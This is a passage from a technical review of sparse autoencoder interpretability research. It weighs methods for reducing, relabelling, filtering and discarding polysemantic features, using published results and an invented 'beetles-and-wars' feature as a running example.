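and the main SAE's loss includes $\lambda_2$ times the average penalty. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length 1, a perfectly rebuilt direction has a penalty of 1. One that the meta-SAE rebuilds with an error of 0.45 has a penalty of 0.64. Training alternates between 10 steps for the main SAE, which move its directions away from their reconstructions, and 5 for the meta-SAE, which tries to catch up.

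The meta-SAE penalty would apply to a beetles-and-wars feature if other features also contained "species" and "war", because the meta-SAE would then learn both directions. If no other feature contained them, the meta-SAE would be unlikely to learn either, and the penalty would be small. Clear features for beetles, ferns and frogs would also be penalised somewhat, because they share a "species" component.

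Levinson tested this on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. The best of nine settings had these results:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Jointly trained SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average strength of correlation between features' firing | 0.00227 | 0.00210 |
| Fuzzing score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Increase in the model's next-token loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

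Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. With the strongest penalty, it rose by 13% to 20%, and the correlation between features increased instead of falling.

The benefits of joint training are smaller than the reported improvements of 7.5% and 7.6% suggest. Joint training reduced the average correlation by only about 2% compared with four other ordinary SAEs, which averaged about 0.00215, and Levinson doesn't explain why the main baseline was higher. If wrong answers count as −1, the fuzzing scores correspond to 61.5% and 62.4% correct. Only 51.6% of matched features scored higher after joint training.

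On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the fuzzing score by 8.6%, but it was the only one of the six settings with a clear gain. Levinson treats this result as tentative because those SAEs hadn't finished training.

### How "too" and "cookies" split

Levinson gives examples of features that joint training seems to have separated. In the ordinary GPT-2 SAE, one feature fired on both "too hot" and "me too". A Gemma feature fired on both baked cookies and browser cookies. The jointly trained SAEs used two features for the first and three for the second:

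| Feature | Fuzzing score | Correlation $\varphi$ with the original feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **"Too", original** | 0.727 | |
| "Too" meaning excessively | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| "Too" meaning also | 0.174 | 0.799 |
| **"Cookies", original** | 0.493 | |
| Food | 0.548 | 0.741 |
| Web privacy and browser storage | 0.345 | 0.875 |
| Web privacy and user tracking | 0.541 | 0.621 |

The correlations show that neither split was clean. For rare features, $\varphi^2$ is approximately the share of the original feature's tokens that the new feature covers, multiplied by the share of the new feature's tokens that the original covers. Since the second share can't exceed 1, the new feature must cover at least a fraction $\varphi^2$ of the original feature's tokens.

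The two "too" features therefore cover at least 50% and 64% of the original feature's tokens. These add up to 114%, so the two fire together on at least 14% of the tokens. For "cookies", the food feature and the first web feature cover at least 55% and 77%, so they overlap on at least 31%. The web feature's label includes the phrase "weaker for food mentions", which suggests that it still fires on some of them.

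Levinson's other two examples may be cleaner. Three features replaced one for "let", and their minimum shares of 48%, 24% and 19% total 91%, so they need not overlap. A feature for "flash" split into one for sudden events and one for Adobe Flash. The Adobe feature scored 0.725, compared to 0.602 for the original.

The fuzzing score is a poor test of whether a feature separates two senses. In Levinson's version, the judge sees a real passage and one in which random tokens replace those that activated the feature most. A judge that knows the feature fires on "too" can often pick the real passage, whichever sense the word has there. This may be why the original feature scored so well even though its label mentioned only excess. The new feature for "me too" scored barely above chance, so it may be less clear than the feature it came from.

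It's uncertain whether the features were mixed before they were split. A feature that fires only on the word "cookies", in both its food and browser senses, is clear, and splitting it by sense only makes the description more detailed. It would be mixed if it also fired on "biscuits" and "browser history".

Both SAEs had the same number of features, so using more of them for "cookies" leaves fewer for everything else. For a fair comparison, Levinson would also need to report how many of the ordinary SAE's features the jointly trained SAE merged, and the results of the same search between two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds.

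### Interactions between features

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) targets a limitation of the ordinary SAE decoder, which can only add features together. If an SAE represents "Starbucks" by adding "star" and "coffee" features, it can't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both, unless it uses a separate feature for the company.

PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds products of features to the decoder:

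$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_k \Big(\sum_i f_i u_{ik}\Big)^2 c_k + \text{a similar cubic term}$$

The weights $u_{ik}$ combine the features into a small number of sums, often 64, and each squared sum adds its own direction $c_k$. This takes much less compute than learning a direction for every pair.

For example, suppose one sum is $0.5 f_{\text{star}} + 0.5 f_{\text{coffee}}$ and another is $0.5 f_{\text{star}} - 0.5 f_{\text{coffee}}$. If the first adds a direction $c$ and the second subtracts it, the result is

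$$\big[(0.5 f_{\text{star}} + 0.5 f_{\text{coffee}})^2 - (0.5 f_{\text{star}} - 0.5 f_{\text{coffee}})^2\big]\,c = f_{\text{star}}\, f_{\text{coffee}}\, c$$

So the decoder adds $c$ only when both features are active.

Koromilas and colleagues report that, across four language models and three types of SAE, classifiers using the features had an average F1 about 8% higher, with similar reconstruction error. On GPT-2 Small, the method needed only 3% more parameters. The strength of the learned interactions had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features occurred together, which suggests that the interactions don't just reflect common pairs.

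These results support the idea that interactions carry useful information, but they don't show that PolySAE has fewer mixed features. A "Starbucks" feature already has a clear meaning, so breaking it into parts doesn't fix a mixed feature. Like Claflin's combination features, the method can't help directly with the beetles-and-wars feature, because its two subjects never occur together.

PolySAE also makes features harder to interpret in one respect, because a feature's effect on the reconstruction depends on which other features are active. Its decoder direction therefore no longer fully describes that effect.

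Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison on SynthSAEBench didn't include PolySAE, MetaSAEs or overlap penalties. PolySAE would be especially useful to test there, because the benchmark's activations are simple sums of concepts. If PolySAE's interaction terms still improved reconstruction, they would probably be fitting accidental overlaps, as Matching Pursuit does.

### Are reproducible features cleaner?

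If mixing is partly an accident of training, keeping only features that reappear in many SAEs should remove some of it. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers some support for this. It compared two SAEs on data with known concept directions and found that features with a close match in the other SAE also tended to be closer to a true direction. The correlation was 0.625, which leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained.

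Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from reproducible features of GPT-2 in four steps:

1. They pooled the features of several SAEs trained with different seeds.
2. They went through the pool in order and dropped any feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already kept.
3. They kept the 16,384 features that reappeared in the largest share of SAEs.
4. They trained the resulting SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

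The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE with the same sparsity and number of features. Changing the training method for a single SAE had usually reduced explained variance more. For example, a ReLU SAE had only 0.3% unstable features but explained 83.3% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with a similar L0 had 9.8% unstable features and explained 89.2%. The pooled SAE avoids this loss, but it requires training several SAEs first.

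Its scores on SAEBench were mixed:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The improvement in interpretability isn't very convincing, because both scores are below the 0.86 that always answering "yes" could score on this test. TPP, which measures whether turning off a feature affects only the intended class, is closer to a test of mixing, and it fell by 16%. None of these differences is strong evidence, though, because they come from one comparison with no error bars.

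Pooling can favour mixed features over clean ones. For example, the first SAE might have a feature that blends "species" and "war" equally, while later SAEs have a clean feature for each. The blend's similarity to each clean feature is just above the 0.7 threshold, so the second step would discard both clean features as duplicates. The third step would then count every SAE with either clean feature as evidence that the blend reappears. A stricter threshold, such as 0.9, would prevent this error.

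Training an SAE on more data can make its features much more reproducible without making them clearer by measures such as automatic interpretability and absorption. In ReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of features matching those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens rose from 28% with 5 million tokens to 47% with 50 million. But automatic interpretability and absorption didn't improve consistently with more data, and the smaller SAEs sometimes did better than the reference.

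*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the Matryoshka loss doesn't ensure that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Does less mixing always cost something?

Mencattini and colleagues argue that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or reconstruction error requires different training data. Most of the results above fit this argument. Matryoshka SAEs and MetaSAEs had higher reconstruction error at the same L0, and Matching Pursuit had lower reconstruction error but worse features.

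However, the argument is about the best possible SAE of a given type and size. Training often falls short of that, for example when features die, so a better method could still reduce mixing without a tradeoff. PolySAE uses a different type of decoder, so a limit for ordinary decoders doesn't directly apply to it.

Matryoshka SAEs also let researchers use more features. In ordinary SAEs, absorption and splitting cancel some of the benefit of adding features, but Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed stable on almost every measure as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. This scaling may be the method's main advantage.

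Changing the training data doesn't avoid the higher error of pure features if the SAE still has to work on ordinary text. In the earlier example with two features and three concepts, the joint feature for species and Latin names had a lower error because 72% of the vectors with a species also had a Latin name. Tripling the number of species vectors without a Latin name would reduce this to 46%, and training would then favour the pure species feature. But on the original text, the SAE with the pure feature would still have about twice the error of the SAE with the joint feature.

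Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed how they chose activation vectors. They repeatedly picked the vector farthest from those already chosen, which gives unusual activations more weight than random sampling does. This improved automatic interpretability in 79% of matched comparisons across models, SAE types and amounts of data, but generally made reconstruction worse. It also did worse than random sampling on SCR and TPP.

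Sparsity could explain some of the improvement in interpretability. In one ReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens, choosing distant vectors reduced L0, the average number of active features, from 1,347 to 1,204, and automatic scores tend to be higher for sparser SAEs. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the scores also rose for a BatchTopK SAE, whose training method fixes that average. The chosen vectors were also 19% to 29% longer than average in Gemma, so the SAEs may have learned features for strong, distinctive activations that are easier to label. Researchers could test whether those features are also less mixed by repeating the comparison on artificial data with known concepts.

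## Relabelling, filtering and discarding unclear features

Researchers who use a published SAE usually can't change how it was trained, but they can write better labels for its unclear features, leave some of those features out of an analysis, or remove their contribution from the model's activations. Relabelling comes first because the usual filters rely on labels, so a bad label can lead researchers to discard a useful feature.

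### Several labels for one feature

An automatic label normally names one concept, so it can't fully describe a mixed feature. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, propose writing five labels for each feature or neuron:

1. They run the model on 512-token excerpts of web text and take 1,000 from the top 1% by average activation. The sample is spread evenly across that 1%, so it isn't just the 1,000 strongest.
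2. A second model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its content, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups.
3. A language model reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens highlighted, and writes a label for the group.
4. They turn the five labels into vectors and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs. A low average suggests that the feature is polysemantic.

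Suppose three of the groups for the beetles-and-wars feature are about species and two are about wars. If labels on the same subject have a similarity of 0.7 and labels on different subjects 0.2, the average is 0.40. A clear species feature would get 0.70, and a noisy feature with five unrelated labels would get 0.20. The noisy feature would look more polysemantic than the one that mixes two concepts, so a low score can't distinguish mixed features from noisy ones.

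To test a feature's label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit the label, then compared how strongly the feature activated on those texts and on 1,000 random ones. The score is the AUC, the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more than a random text does, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE | Gemma Scope SAE |
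| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best competing method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

According to the paper's text, the best PRISM label scores highest everywhere except on Gemma Scope, where Neuronpedia's labels do slightly better. But in the table, PRISM only ties on the GPT-2 Small SAE by this measure, and on the Gemma Scope SAE its best label scores below all three competing methods, although the confidence intervals overlap.

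Choosing the best of five labels after seeing their scores also inflates the result. Each score comes from only ten texts, so the best of five meaningless labels would score about 0.61 by chance. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is far above that, so the gain there is real. But the average PRISM label did no better than the single label from the competing method.

PRISM may suit neurons better than SAE features because it averages activation over 512 tokens and groups the excerpts by their overall content. If an SAE feature fires on one word, the groups will mostly reflect whatever else the excerpts are about. The test was also hard for every method on GPT-2 Small. Texts written from PRISM's best label had a higher average activation than random text for only 29% of features.

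Kopf and colleagues report that Gemma Scope features had the most similar labels of any they studied, which they interpret as a sign of monosemanticity. Those labels were also the least accurate, with an average AUC below chance. A feature's five labels can all be wrong in the same way, so their similarity is weak evidence of monosemanticity until the labels have passed a test of accuracy.

In a small study, seven people rated how varied the labels were for eight features, and their ratings broadly agreed with the score. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of groups may not capture every concept, and that strong activations don't show how a feature responds to rare patterns. Both limits matter for mixed features. For example, text about wars activates the beetles-and-wars feature more weakly than text about beetles, so it could be missing from the top 1%.

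### Labels that face tests

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, have a language model run experiments on a feature before settling on a label. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate the feature most and writes four possible explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system measures the actual activation. GPT-5 then does one of four things:

- accepts the explanation, if the activation is strong
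- rejects it, if several tests fail
- refines it, if the activation is partial
- keeps it but writes a different test, if the result contradicts it

Finally, GPT-5 combines the accepted explanations into one description, which can list several concepts.

Relabelling often makes labels narrower. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but it didn't fire on "won't" or "don't", so the new label mentions only "can't". Another feature seems to be mixed. It fires on "amnesty" and also on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The last three contain "mst", but the feature doesn't fire on "Amsterdam" or "hamster", which contain it too, so those letters alone don't explain when it fires.

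Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on ten random features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the label, that activate the feature at more than half of its highest known activation. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score. These are averages over the four layers:

| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
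| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

(The Qwen features come from a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE that predicts a later activation instead of rebuilding the same one.)

Generative accuracy rose at all 12 layers. Some of that rise is expected, because SAGE selects explanations by testing them on sentences it writes, and generative accuracy is measured in nearly the same way. The smaller rise in predictive accuracy is a fairer estimate of how much better the labels describe ordinary text.

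Generative accuracy can also favour an incomplete label. Suppose the beetles-and-wars feature fires at strength 8 on species and 3 on wars, so a sentence counts only if it activates the feature above 4. The label "species" could score 1.0, while the more complete label "species or wars" would score 0.5 if half of the sentences were about wars. SAGE also starts from the ten passages with the strongest activations, which might not include any about wars. Starting it with passages from the whole activation range would be an easy improvement.

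The method uses about 26,500 tokens per round of testing. One round for each feature in a 16,384-feature SAE would take over 400 million tokens, so the method makes more sense for a shortlist of features than for a whole dictionary.

### Filters by frequency, label score and relevance

Most analyses use only some of an SAE's features, and each common way of choosing them has its own blind spot.

A frequency filter drops features that fire too often or too rarely. It takes little compute and needs no labels. It removes many features that readers can't interpret, but it also removes dense features that track position or parts of speech, and rare features that may be the only ones for an unusual subject.

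A label-score filter keeps features whose labels predict their activations well. With a detection-score cut-off of 0.8, the beetles-and-wars feature could pass or fail depending on its label and on which passages the test used.

A feature that passes a label-score filter can still be less interpretable than its score suggests. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which trains features that are either on or off, draws this conclusion from one feature with perfect detection and fuzzing scores. Zhang and Wang found that dominant features tend to have slightly worse labels, so filtering by label score can also remove a large part of the activation.

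A relevance filter keeps features related to a topic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses one to look for traces of quirks that researchers had trained into small models, such as one about Italian food. A language model classifies each feature as relevant or not based on its Neuronpedia label. The study reports both the share of firing features that are relevant and their share of the total activation. Reporting both is useful because a few relevant features can account for a lot of activation.

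This kind of filter can't find a concept that the label leaves out. If the beetles-and-wars feature is labelled "species", a search for features about war will miss it. Labels are also often wrong, as the hand check by Meng and colleagues showed.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, also use activations. They wanted features for the concepts in a biology textbook, and compared it with textbooks on world history and geology:

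1. They dropped features that were barely active on the biology book.
2. They ranked the rest by how much more active they were on biology than on the other books, and by how concentrated they were in particular chapters. The top 30,000 made the shortlist.
3. They dropped features with no label, or with a label that described only surface form.
4. A language model read passages from all three books and judged whether the labelled concept was visible in the biology passages, whether it belonged to biology, and whether it was distinctive compared with the other books.

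The second and fourth steps could remove the beetles-and-wars feature. Suppose 10% of sentences in the biology book describe species and 12% of sentences in the history book recount wars. At the firing rates used earlier (88% on species, 79% on wars and 1% on other text), the feature fires on about 10% of the sentences in each book. A clear species feature would fire on about 10% of sentences in the biology book and 1% in the history book. The mixed feature might still reach the shortlist if it fired mostly in a few chapters, but the language model would receive passages about sieges and could reasonably classify the feature as not distinctive.

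If no other feature represented species, the filter would have removed one of the concepts it was meant to find. With only the geology book for comparison, the same feature would probably pass as a clean species feature.

The surviving features recovered the biology book's structure, in that features from the same chapter tended to occur together. But the filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, as Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge, which weakens this evidence. The result also doesn't show how many biology concepts the filter removed. They could measure that by listing some concepts from the book in advance and counting how many still had a feature at each step.

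### Limiting false discoveries

A search through thousands of features for ones related to a task will turn up some that seem related only by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature's activations. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but they carry no extra information about the task. Enkhbayar trains one classifier on the originals and the knockoffs together and computes, for each feature $j$,

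$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the knockoff. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are flukes. The method selects every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

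$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the target for the false discovery rate, the average share of selected features that are flukes.

For example, suppose 12 features have these values:

0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, −0.25, 0.20, 0.15, −0.10, 0.05, −0.04

With $q = 0.2$, some possible thresholds are:

| Threshold $t$ | Features at or below $-t$ | Features at or above $t$ | Ratio | Allowed? |
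| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.41 | 0 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.33 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | No |
| 0.15 | 1 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 | No |

No lower threshold works either, so $\tau = 0.33$ and the method selects the first six features.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He tested the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and selected 129 at $q = 0.1$.

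The 10% limit is guaranteed only if the knockoffs have the right distribution. The knockoffs came from a Gaussian approximation, which can take negative values, while SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero, so the limit is approximate at best. Testing only the 512 most active features also leaves out rare ones that could be strongly related to sentiment.

Enkhbayar's test selects features that help to predict sentiment once the classifier has the other features. A clear feature for French text would fail this test, and so could a clear feature for praise if a near-duplicate already carried the same information. Enkhbayar describes the unselected features, about 75% of the 512, as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't show this.

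The method tests whether a feature is associated with a task, and a feature with several meanings can pass. If the task were to tell biology texts from recipes, the method could easily select the beetles-and-wars feature, because species descriptions activate it and recipes don't. Knockoffs are therefore useful for deciding which features to examine more closely, but the selected features still need labels and tests.

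Filtering out very active features before the test could also have discarded most of the strongest results, because eight of the ten features with the highest $W_j$ fired on more than a quarter of the inputs.

### Three meanings of discarding

Researchers can "discard" a feature by hiding it from an analysis, by setting it to zero, or by retraining the SAE without it.

Hiding a feature leaves the model and the SAE unchanged but makes the explanation incomplete. If the beetles-and-wars feature makes up 6% of the activation on a passage about beetles, an explanation that hides it is missing that 6%, and readers won't know unless the researcher reports it. Hiding features can also distort comparisons between SAEs. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, on-off features were easier to interpret, but the SAEs also produced uninterpretable features that fired extremely often, which cancelled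 out the benefit. An evaluation that hid those features would have made the method look like a clear success.

There are two ways to set a feature to zero, and both change what the rest of the model receives. The first replaces the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction minus the feature, which also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the second, which subtracts the feature's contribution from the original activation vector.

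The small example from the start, with $x = (1.0, 2.0, 0.7)$, shows the difference. Feature B contributes $0.5 \times (0, 0, 1)$.

| Method | Result | Squared distance from $x$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction without B | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 0.69 |
| Original minus B's contribution | (1.0, 2.0, 0.2) | 0.25 |

Subtraction disturbs the model less, so it gives a better measure of what the feature itself does. However, it leaves 0.2 in B's direction, because the SAE underestimated how much was there.

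Subtracting a mixed feature can remove only part of one concept and also distort another. Suppose "species" and "war" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the feature points halfway between them. A passage about beetles has the activation $(2, 0)$, meaning 2 of "species" and none of "war". The feature fires at 1.41 and contributes $(1, 1)$, so subtracting it leaves $(1, -1)$. Half of "species" remains, and the model now receives a negative amount of "war".

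Masking unstable features in GPT-2 has a small effect on average, but it could have a large effect on rare words, so the features may not be safe to remove.

When a researcher deletes a feature and retrains the SAE, the remaining features may take over what it represented, which can mix other concepts into clean features. In the earlier insect and beetle example, an SAE with a clean feature for each concept reconstructs everything perfectly. If the researcher deletes the beetle feature and retrains, the lowest error comes from mixing some "beetle" into the insect feature, as in hedging. Retraining may also replace other features that she had already labelled. Retraining makes the most sense when she can also add features or change L0, so that the SAE has room to represent the removed concepts separately.

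*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that activating passages only show where a feature appears, so it also examines which of the model's components each feature reads from and writes to. A feature with no readable pattern in its passages could still have a recognisable function in the model, which is worth checking before discarding it.

### Discovering patterns and acting on known ones

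How much an unclear feature matters depends on what the SAE is used for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are better for finding unspecified concepts than for acting on ones chosen in advance.

Two large comparisons tested SAEs on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than ones that used the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than SAE features for making a model write about a chosen concept.

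Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest that detection suffers because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Prompting works well because developers train language models to follow instructions.

In the cited successes, the researchers did not choose a concept in advance. Movva and colleagues used SAE features to find what predicts engagement with news headlines, and raters found the resulting hypotheses more helpful than those from other methods. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. They confirmed this by intervening on the model.

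Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept and test the pattern without using the feature. If the feature was unreliable, this test should reveal it. A detector or steering method that relies on the feature has no such second step, so the feature's errors carry over into its results.

This is a good reason to tolerate false leads, but the later test can't recover a pattern that the SAE didn't suggest. Suppose a magazine's articles take 6 minutes to read on average, and the ones that activate the beetles-and-wars feature take 9. A researcher labels the feature "species" and hypothesizes that articles about species are longer. In fact, those articles take 6 minutes, and articles about wars take 12. When she checks which articles are about species and compares reading times, she correctly rejects the hypothesis, but she finds the real pattern only if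 she goes back to the feature and notices the wars.

The two subjects could also cancel out in the feature's average. If species articles took 3 minutes and war articles took 9, the average would be 6, and nobody would notice the feature.

Discovery also depends on precise features. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that if the "rabbit" feature had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had planned the rhyme. So their argument supports keeping unclear features in an exploratory search, but not leaving them unexamined once they seem to matter.

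They accept that SAEs may still be useful for known concepts and cite more recent positive results. Someone who thinks the most important problems, such as steering a model away from a particular behaviour, involve known concepts could agree with all their evidence and still see little reason to invest in SAEs.

### A procedure for the beetles-and-wars feature

These steps put the cheap and reversible options first. The numbers are the invented ones used throughout.

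1. **Test the label on new passages from the whole activation range.** In the earlier tests, "species or wars" covered far more of the activating passages than "species" did, so the researcher changes the label and records that 13 of the 100 passages remain unexplained.
2. **Measure how much the feature contributes to the texts of interest.** At 6% of the activation on a passage about beetles, it is too large to hide without saying so.
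3. **Look for a cleaner substitute.** This could be a species feature in the same SAE or a larger one. If she can collect labelled examples, it could also be a classifier trained directly on the model's activations.
4. **Choose an action that suits the purpose.**

| Purpose | What to do with the feature |
| --- | --- |
| Explaining one output | Keep it, and use the text to say which subject activated it |
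| Searching a dataset for patterns | Keep it, then label the data for species and wars separately |
| Detecting species | Use a substitute, unless the texts contain almost no wars |
| Steering towards species, or removing them | Use a substitute, because the feature also affects war |
| Reporting how clean the SAE is | Keep it in the sample and count it as mixed |

How well a polysemantic feature detects one of its meanings can depend heavily on the text. One example is a feature that activates on passages about both species and wars. In a biology book where 30% of passages describe species and none describe wars, about 97% of the passages that activate the feature would be about species. In a news archive where 2% describe species and 6% describe wars, only about 24% would be.

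If the first step had found no description that worked, the researcher would keep the feature in the analysis as "unexplained" and report its share of the activation. Setting it to zero would then be an experiment to find out what it does. Retraining would be worthwhile only if such features made up enough of the activation to affect the conclusions.
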